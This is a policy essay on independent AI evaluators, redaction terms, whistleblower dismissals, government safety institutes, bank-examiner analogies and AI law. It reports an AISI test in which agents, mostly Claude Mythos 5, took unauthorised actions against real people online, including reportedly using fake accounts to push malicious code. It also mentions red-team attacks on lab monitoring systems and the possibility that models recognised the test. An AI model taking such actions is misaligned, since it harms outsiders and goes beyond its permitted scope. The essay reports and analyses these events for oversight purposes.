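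The May review is good evidence that Anthropic will let an evaluator call its reasoning inadequate. It is weaker evidence about redaction, because METR could explain what was wrong with a survey without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. The original report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR also did not dispute the reassuring conclusion. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond to an evaluator that wanted to write that a model was too dangerous to use.

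### OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its four months at OpenAI. One will cover whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. The other will cover tests, internal use, and whether anyone would detect an attempt at subversion. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can assess those conclusions.

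The ban on removing a finding because it is unfavourable is sensible but hard to enforce. An embarrassing fact about a lab's training is usually confidential as well, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead. The right to explain the effect of a redaction is probably more useful. If OpenAI removed the only strong evidence for a conclusion, Apollo could tell readers that the remaining evidence was weak, and OpenAI would have to decide whether keeping the secret was worth making readers suspicious.

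Apollo faces a stricter rule about conversations. It cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and describe how this limits its conclusions.

Requiring attestation is reasonable because an engineer may misremember a date or describe a plan that managers had already dropped, and an attestation makes the company take responsibility for the facts. But if an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor for two weeks during training, and no log survived, Apollo could not report this without OpenAI's agreement. It could write only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something relevant, and readers would have to guess whether that was a trivial disagreement or a serious failure.

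Another drawback of the rule is that Apollo would normally have to tell OpenAI what it had heard in order to request an attestation. If the team was small, OpenAI could often work out who had said it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees had reason to worry about that. At the start of October 2026, six weeks before OpenAI announced the agreement with Apollo, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential company information with an outside safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

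Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was that she had opened an executive's email. She replied that she had received access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

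The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside auditors could see. They also denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to a news site.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "breach of trust" and saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader strongly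 agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, though an employer may have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public. Wang's case gives some support to the company's statement that the matter involved more than METR. But by saying that the problem went "beyond" work with an outside evaluator, OpenAI implied that this work was part of it.

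The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. If employees saw the company's main contact for METR lose his job and weren't told what he had done wrong, they would have good reason to answer only the questions evaluators ask. Academics in the Facebook election study had the same trouble with Meta's researchers. Employee-like access is supposed to avoid this by letting evaluators talk to the people who know where the problems are.

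A lab could reduce the fear by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an embedded evaluator. It could treat a good-faith disclosure to an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement differently from a leak to a journalist or a competitor. Someone outside the employee's chain of command could review any accusation before the lab acted on it. The evaluator could also promise not to name its sources to the lab, although the attestation rule would make that promise hard to keep.

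The former employees' greatest fear has not come true. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and on 22 October they published their results, including new vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced four assessors in November, and METR was one of them. There is more evidence for the former employees' concern about scope, since METR's first assessment covers a single training run.

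### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

Two weeks before the letter, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She calls this evidence transparency. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Durably reducing the risk that people lose control of AI will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.
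2. Nobody can write good standards yet, because people have no shared understanding of how large the risk is, what each company does about it, or how well those efforts work.
3. Verifying the companies' present claims would not provide that understanding, because most are too vague to prove or disprove and they leave out important questions.
4. People therefore need far more concrete evidence, and outside investigators can produce some of it.
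5. The evidence is most useful in public, where rival labs, independent scientists and critics of the investigators can all examine it.

Cotra gives a separate reason for each audience in the last step. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately with competitors, so they learn mostly from one another's published papers and reports, which seldom contain enough detail to copy a method. Scientists outside the labs would suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than lab employees from faster progress, so they would probably accept different trade-offs between safety and speed. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a lab can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

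Cotra wants investigators to disclose enough that readers have to trust them not to lie, but don't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. This does not require complete disclosure. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code, and Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could.

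The argument that verification comes too early conflicts with Apollo's plan to organise its work around a lab's safety claims. Apollo's four claims about subversion partly answer this objection because they are more specific than most of what labs publish. An evaluator could also test such claims and publish the evidence, so the two approaches are compatible.

The case for publishing evidence is easier to challenge than the case for producing it. A standards body could read confidential evidence from every lab and publish only the resulting standard. Cotra replies that people have tried private sharing between labs and found it very difficult. That is a good answer while sharing is voluntary, but a body with legal power to demand the evidence might do better. Outsiders still could not judge the evaluators. Cotra works for one of them, METR, which would gain standing from being able to publish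 more but would also face more criticism.

### Security, trade secrets and acceleration

Publishing some evidence would help an attacker evade a lab's monitors, and the attacker could be a model that has learned to search the internet. Evaluators accept the need for confidentiality in their own work. METR's confidentiality policy (2026) limits information about non-public models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it by codename. But security problems are often temporary. The October report on OpenAI's monitoring described the system as it existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had since patched the faults that affected its live systems, though METR had not verified this.

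Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information from the public, but while access is voluntary, a lab whose methods appear in an evaluator's report can stop inviting evaluators. Disclosure could also discourage a lab from looking for problems. METR acknowledged both dangers in a 2025 note on what companies should share, according to a summary on the website PulseAugur.

The worry about acceleration has most force against Cotra's position, because both appeal to the same danger. Evidence about why research is speeding up, published to warn people about a race, may show other labs how to speed up too. In the November assessment, the worry would justify removing a description of a new training method, but not necessarily a total that reveals only how fast the company is moving. Only Anthropic and METR know how many of the cuts were of each kind.

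### Making redactions easier to trust

METR already publishes a short redaction statement with its reports. In the pilot with four labs, METR stated that the labs had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The November assessment added a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers who know where the gaps are can at least trust the affected conclusions less. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret, but it could still say whether the hidden evidence, taken together, pointed to faster or slower progress than the published numbers. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the hidden case was stronger, but readers should not have to infer this from METR's tone.

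Contracts could also make each redaction expire, perhaps after a year, unless the lab gave a new reason for keeping it. Labs' methods spread and go out of date quickly, so many commercial secrets would be worth little by then, but a lasting weakness in a biological safeguard could stay secret. Text restored this late would not help anyone decide whether to release the original model, but it would let other researchers check whether METR had read the evidence well. An evaluator that expected such a check would have another reason to be careful. Publication delays also need a limit, probably of weeks, because labs release models so often.

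A second cleared reader, from outside both the lab and the evaluator, could help sooner. This person would read the full report and publish a judgement on whether each cut fitted the lab's stated reason. METR did something similar in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions to Anthropic's own report. In November 2026 METR wrote the assessment itself, and nobody reviewed the redactions to it. The second reader would need the same security arrangements as the evaluator, and the lab should not choose the person alone. Labs would dislike giving their secrets to another outsider, but one more reader adds little risk when the evaluator's team has already seen everything, and the public would no longer depend on a single organisation's word.

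Evaluators can instead send the full report to people with power over the lab. Under the White House Accord, the outside evaluator's reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. Such a committee could read the unredacted evidence and stop a model release. But it would owe its duties to the company, and the public might never learn that it had received a warning or how it responded.

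Mowshowitz would rather involve legislators. He accepted the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but he supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He thought members of Congress should want to see the full assessment and whatever else the company knows. They might understand less of the evidence than METR does, and some might leak it. But a subpoena is the only one of these measures that would not need Anthropic's consent.

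## What changes when government runs the intermediary or law requires it?

Congress has the legal power to subpoena Anthropic. METR has no such power, and neither do the government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States. The institutes need a lab's consent, just as a nonprofit like METR does. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but none of these laws requires a lab to give outside evaluators the access that METR now has at Anthropic.

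### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament never passed a law to establish it, so ministers can change its remit by announcement. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed it, told it to concentrate on national security risks and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

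AISI has grown from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 now. Labs give it access to their models voluntarily, and by mid-2026 it had announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Labs let it test models with some safety filters switched off, and one of its teams has attacked the systems that labs use to monitor AI internally.

AISI also publishes results that labs would probably rather keep private. On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House Accord, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. The report is fairly good evidence of AISI's independence, because AISI will need OpenAI's cooperation for future tests. But outsiders cannot tell what AISI has found and decided not to publish.

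### The American centre and its three names

The US Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute after President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute kept operating. That June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The president of ARI, an advocacy group, welcomed that it would continue its "core mission under a new name" and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority.

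The centre has since changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, Trump said the government would officially call AI "superintelligence". Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit.

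CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, guards against foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and works for American dominance of international standards. These last two tasks are in tension with the testing. If CAISSI found an American model dangerous, a foreign government could cite the finding to support the regulation that CAISSI is supposed to resist.

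CAISI's agreements with labs have also changed with the administration. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release. It also said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A lab that signed in 2024 was therefore working under different terms two years later, though it had been free to refuse them.

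The American centre has much less money than its British counterpart, which has £66 million a year. Congress gave the American centre $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). This matched the two previous years, as Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* points out, although models had become much more numerous and capable. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger centre, puts the operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

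The centre has published some of its work on American models. In late 2024 it and AISI reported joint tests of an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1. Its recent public assessments include those of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, again with AISI, Kimi K3. Other findings may stay secret. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes an executive order that lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share certain assessments of advanced models with developers and researchers. The letter argues that open findings benefit the whole field. A government evaluator can see classified evidence about attackers that METR cannot, but it may then be unable to tell the public, or even the lab, what it concluded.

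### How AISI disclosed its own failure

In July 2026 AISI itself had an embarrassing incident to disclose. While it was testing whether AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, some of them took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

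AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the software-sharing site where much of the activity took place, and worked with the company to notify users the agents had contacted. It also got in touch with other affected parties. It said its investigation had found no resulting harm, but that in several cases only the vigilance of the people targeted had prevented harm.

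The report openly describes AISI's own mistakes. Staff had deliberately left internet access open and had not told the agents to stay offline. They had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agents to treat going beyond the intended limits as necessary to succeed. Nobody had set up a system to monitor the evaluation as it ran. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models became more capable. It still called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a generous description given that it took three days to notice the problem.

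On the day of the disclosure, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely as they become more capable, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That wording emphasizes the testing more than the model, though the company also promised an investigation. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in its own tests but left the British incident for later.

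On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic both published again. AISI staff released a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). AISI (2026) summarised it in a blog post and noted that Anthropic had done its analysis independently. Anthropic published that analysis as *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

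AISI and Anthropic each had a reason to put more of the blame on the other. AISI was mainly at fault if bad test design caused the incident, but Anthropic had the larger problem if Mythos 5 would have behaved badly in a well-designed test too. Readers can trust two accounts from parties with opposing interests more than one account from either. Joint funding by car makers and their regulator made people trust the Health Effects Institute for much the same reason.

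AISI's and Anthropic's accounts agree on the basic facts. AISI reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models, or about 8 percent. Anthropic reported them in 9 of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, or about 21 percent. The tenth run with unauthorised actions used OpenAI's model. Anthropic therefore chose the figure less flattering to itself, although AISI had also published the numbers needed to calculate that figure.

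They disagreed about why newer models got better results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the test. The first explanation would be better for Anthropic, which sells the models. If Anthropic had published alone, readers might not have known that the question was open.

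AISI also wanted an independent review. In August it said it intended to ask METR, but the two were still working out the scope. METR is well qualified for the work, but it gets some of its money from AISI and needs Anthropic's permission for much of its other research. The field is so small that it is hard to think of a reviewer with the right skills and no tie to AISI or Anthropic.

When AISI disclosed the incident, there was no settled standard for how quickly or fully an evaluator should do so. The Record reported that this and similar incidents had raised questions about disclosure standards and liability. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

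Prompt disclosure probably helped AISI's credibility with the public, since people are more likely to believe a body's reports of labs' errors if it also reports its own. The effect on labs is less certain. They had trusted AISI with versions of their models that had fewer safeguards, and its controls proved inadequate. A lab that wanted to limit AISI's access could now cite security as a respectable reason, and no law would prevent it from doing so.

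### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Dario Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, and Anthropic used the comparison again when it admitted METR's team in October. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the company likened the team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The daily work is indeed similar. Both sit in the firm's offices, read internal records and talk to the people who take the risks. But American bank examiners have several legal powers or protections that METR lacks:

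- A bank cannot refuse an examination or end one that is going badly. Anthropic's separate agreement with METR to investigate the company's own test incidents ran for eight weeks, and METR could extend it only if Anthropic agreed.
- Examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR.
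- Supervisors can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and remove its executives. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them.
- Examiners can measure a bank against binding rules, such as how much capital it must hold. When it hired Accenture, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.
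- Federal law lets a bank show its regulator a legally privileged document without giving up the right to withhold it from everyone else. A lab that shows such a document to METR has no comparable guarantee.

An evaluator's rights can also change from one contract to the next, whereas a bank does not negotiate with its examiner over who controls the findings. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports, METR published a review of part of the company's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, because the parties had agreed on terms before the announcement. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

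METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. American regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors, so outsiders seldom learn what an examiner found until a bank has failed. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Publicity is METR's only way to put pressure on a lab, whereas examiners don't need it because the regulator can force a bank to act.

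The comparison with bank examiners would hold if a government gave METR or a similar body the same powers. Even then, experience with banks gives some reason for caution.

### Examiners who deferred to banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. Based on interviews that Beim and a small team held inside the New York Fed, the 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors and who sought agreement until a finding had lost most of its force. They also deferred too much to the banks. One person recalled seeing examiners captured, meaning that they came to share the outlook of the firm they were supposed to watch, within three weeks of starting. Beim recommended hiring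 people who would speak up, even if some of them proved disruptive.

The report rests on a small number of interviews at one institution, but a later dispute was similar. The New York Fed placed Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, at Goldman Sachs and fired her in 2012 after seven months. She had secretly recorded meetings, and she said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the firm's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. The pressure she described came from her own employer, so a government that embedded evaluators in AI labs would have to protect them from their managers as well as from the labs.

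*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) measures how much leniency affects results, which interviews cannot show. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, usually on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. Both use the same rating scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. Since they rate the same bank and the schedule determines whose turn it is, a consistent difference in their ratings has to come mainly from the examiners.

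Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed those downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse asset quality and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge. Where state examiners were more lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy and that some had fewer resources. They found no support for the common suspicion that examiners are lenient because they hope for a job at the bank. An honest official can be too gentle with a bank out of worry for the jobs it provides in the state.

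The same thing could happen with AI. A national institute may go easy on labs it sees as important to the country's economy or its competition with China, and CAISI's remit expressly includes promoting American technology. A waiting period before evaluators can join a lab would not address this. Rotation might help if two evaluators from different countries or with different funders took turns at each lab and used the same scale. Somebody could then compare their verdicts, as Agarwal and colleagues did. But AI models change much faster than banks, so evaluators who visited a year apart would in effect be examining different products. They would have to work at shorter intervals or rate the same saved checkpoint.

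Banks can also influence who supervises them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Both agencies were funded by fees from the firms they supervised, so the move shifted income from one to the other. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the financial crisis. Laws that let an AI lab choose among competing official evaluators could give those evaluators the same incentive to attract and keep the firms they oversee, even if every evaluator had strong powers.

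Bank examiners sometimes find a problem but fail to make the bank fix it. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Its supervisors had the access and powers that AI evaluators want but did not use them forcefully enough. Those powers are still useful, because METR could not have forced a bank to fix anything either, and a government can at least order its supervisors to act faster.

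### What the law required in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The requirement to use outside testers comes from a voluntary code of practice, not the Act itself. Companies can follow the code, published in July 2025, to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the terms on outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign.

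Under the code, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or no riskier. It can also skip it if an early search for suitable evaluators, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because evaluators are scarce, the second exception could matter a good deal.

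After release, a company that has signed must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow its disclosure policy, and in most cases it cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This gives researchers in Europe much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. These terms cover tests of the model but not training records or internal use.

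The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to start using these powers on 2 August 2026. They are the closest thing in AI to a bank examiner's right of entry, although the Commission would use them case by case and would not station staff permanently at the company.

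California rejected compulsory audits and later required disclosure instead. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say how much outside evaluators were involved, though a lab that used none can comply by saying so. Labs must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a large lab.

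SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators. An engineer who told METR about a disabled monitor, rather than the attorney general, would have to rely on other law or the lab's goodwill. After the dismissals at OpenAI, adding evaluators bound by confidentiality to the list of protected recipients would be a simple improvement.

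Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but will not have to hire an outside auditor. The law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. If the state later gives the office the task of examining developers, its staff could draw on colleagues who know how to examine a reluctant company.

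American federal law has no equivalent requirement for outside evaluation, and the White House Accord is voluntary. At the end of September, Trump named the Justice Department and the FBI as bodies that could deal with wrongdoing. They can investigate after a crime, but they would not normally examine a model before release.

Some legislators have preferred to license private verifiers. SB 813, a California bill that stalled in 2025, would have let the state approve independent organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection if they were sued. Under such a scheme, the state would set minimum qualifications for verifiers, which the Accord lacks. But developers would still pick their verifier and would want the protection as cheaply as possible, so the verifiers could end up like the auditors in Gujarat before the reform. The state could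 prevent this by assigning verifiers itself and checking a sample of their work.

| Rule | Terms on outside evaluation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies that sign the code must use independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can demand access | Act in force, with enforcement powers from August 2026; code voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators | In force since January 2026 |
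| New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory outside audit | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Companies promise an external auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |
| California's SB 813 | State would license private verifiers | Stalled in 2025 |

### Legal force and changes of government

A law can keep a lab from leaving when an evaluation becomes uncomfortable, which no contract has done so far. But an evaluator with legal backing relies on the government to maintain that backing, and how much this matters depends on who can change the arrangement. British ministers changed AISI's remit with an announcement. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in a day. Changing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature or a successful court challenge, and changing the EU's AI Act would require the European Parliament and most member states to agree.

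A statute can also lose force without being repealed. California's attorney general decides whether to enforce SB 53, and the Commission decides whether to open a case against a lab, so a government that wants to attract AI companies can bring few cases. American states also face federal pressure. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

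Government institutes have so far lasted better than this list of dangers suggests. Both the British and the American institute survived a change of governing party and are still testing models. But AISI's work no longer covers bias, and CAISI's now includes promoting American technology. An outsider who trusted either institute in 2024 because of its whole remit would have to reconsider that trust in 2026. A private evaluator can change direction too, but its donors and staff can refuse to follow, whereas civil servants who dislike a new remit usually have to accept it or resign.

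The risks from labs and from governments would be easier to manage if no single institution faced both. Legislators could require labs to admit a qualified evaluator and answer its questions, while the evaluator stayed outside the government and took its money from several sources. The evaluator could then survive a minister cutting its funding, and a lab that lost patience with it would still have to let it in. The Health Effects Institute worked in roughly this way, because the 1977 law made car makers answer to their regulator while the institute kept its own board. The arrangement would still depend on the regulator, because if it stopped enforcing the duty, the evaluator would again need the lab's permission.

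Some protections don't need an active regulator. The EU code limits publication delays to 30 business days, and this limit works whenever an evaluator publishes once that period ends and the lab takes no action. A law could also void any contract term that lets a lab veto an evaluator's conclusions, giving the evaluator a defence if the lab sued. Courts would have to apply the law, but no minister or agency would need to bring a case.

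## How do evaluation consortia and university partnerships handle company influence?

Laws that protect an evaluator's report do little to protect research that several companies fund together. In a consortium or university partnership, a company rarely needs to suppress a finding, because it can influence which questions researchers study and which models they may test. Its influence depends largely on who governs the organization. Labs govern the Frontier Model Forum, company staff share the work with academics and volunteers at MLCommons, and evaluators run the AI Evaluator Forum.

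### The Frontier Model Forum's research fund

In October 2023 the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered the money with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

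Meridian approached the AI Safety Fund's first recipients itself, then opened the fund to competition in November 2024. The fund's call for cybersecurity research, *RFP* (2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy and justify any limits on access to their results. The fund also promised that critical views of its funders would not rule out a proposal. By December 2025, 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals across several calls had received a total of more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

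The fund paid only for work on deployed models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rule probably had more effect on what researchers could find than the promise to tolerate critics, which dealt with the most obvious danger. A grantee could measure how much a released chatbot helps a hacker, but could not study an early checkpoint or the agents that a lab uses internally. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose before release. The rule also made it harder for a lab to obstruct a project it disliked, because anyone can buy access to a deployed model.

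Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the AI Safety Fund directly. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". An organisation with lab representatives on its board therefore now decides which bottlenecks are urgent, though nothing suggests that the labs wanted Meridian to close. The fund's independence depended on one contractor staying in business, whereas the founders of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) gave it a permanent independent board. The fund was also small. METR alone reported commitments about seven times as large over six months of 2026.

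The Frontier Model Forum's publications leave its member firms a good deal of discretion. In a report on outside assessments, the Forum describes how the firms use them "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add independent methods or bring in expertise. The firms themselves mostly decide when an assessment is appropriate.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would nevertheless build on the Forum. It proposes that labs pool money in an assessment fund, with the Forum convening its founders to make the first payment. The article is right that philanthropy is unpredictable, but if the Forum also ended up running the fund, the labs could gain more influence together than they gave up separately. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead recommends an independent body that would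 both accredit and fund evaluators.

### MLCommons and its safety grades

MLCommons is an industry consortium, backed by several dozen technology firms, that mostly measures how fast computers run AI. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots. The working group behind the test included academics from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven, civil society representatives, and technical experts from Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Volunteers need no experience to join, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. The group collects tests, decides which ones make up a benchmark, and works on its governance.

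Company employees therefore help write the tests that will be used to evaluate their employers' products. They know how people use chatbots and which questions are ambiguous, but they also have a reason to prefer questions that their employers' products can pass. Academics and volunteers can object, but people whose employers pay for their time can attend more meetings than volunteers can.

AILuminate sends a chatbot thousands of prompts, and a set of AI models judges whether its answers are safe. The chatbot gets an overall grade, such as "Very Good", and a grade for each type of hazard. MLCommons keeps the full set of prompts and the official judging system secret so that companies cannot train their models on the prompts.

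MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also allow people to quote only official results that MLCommons has published, and forbid comparing them with results from other benchmarks. These rules stop a company from advertising a flattering practice score, but they forbid an academic from publishing a poor one, or from pointing out that a chatbot with a good AILuminate grade did badly on another test. It is unclear how far MLCommons could enforce the rules against a critic who never agreed to them.

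The guidelines do not let a company veto a published grade, but a company can choose not to request one. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, it can first take a practice test that uses the same judging system and a random sample of about half the prompts, then contact MLCommons when it is ready for the official test.

A practice score predicts the official one very well. Suppose that the full set has 24,000 prompts, the practice test uses 12,000 of them, and a chatbot answers 1 percent of the practice prompts unsafely. Half of the full set is already known, so the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) for the full set is

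√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 12,000 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0006

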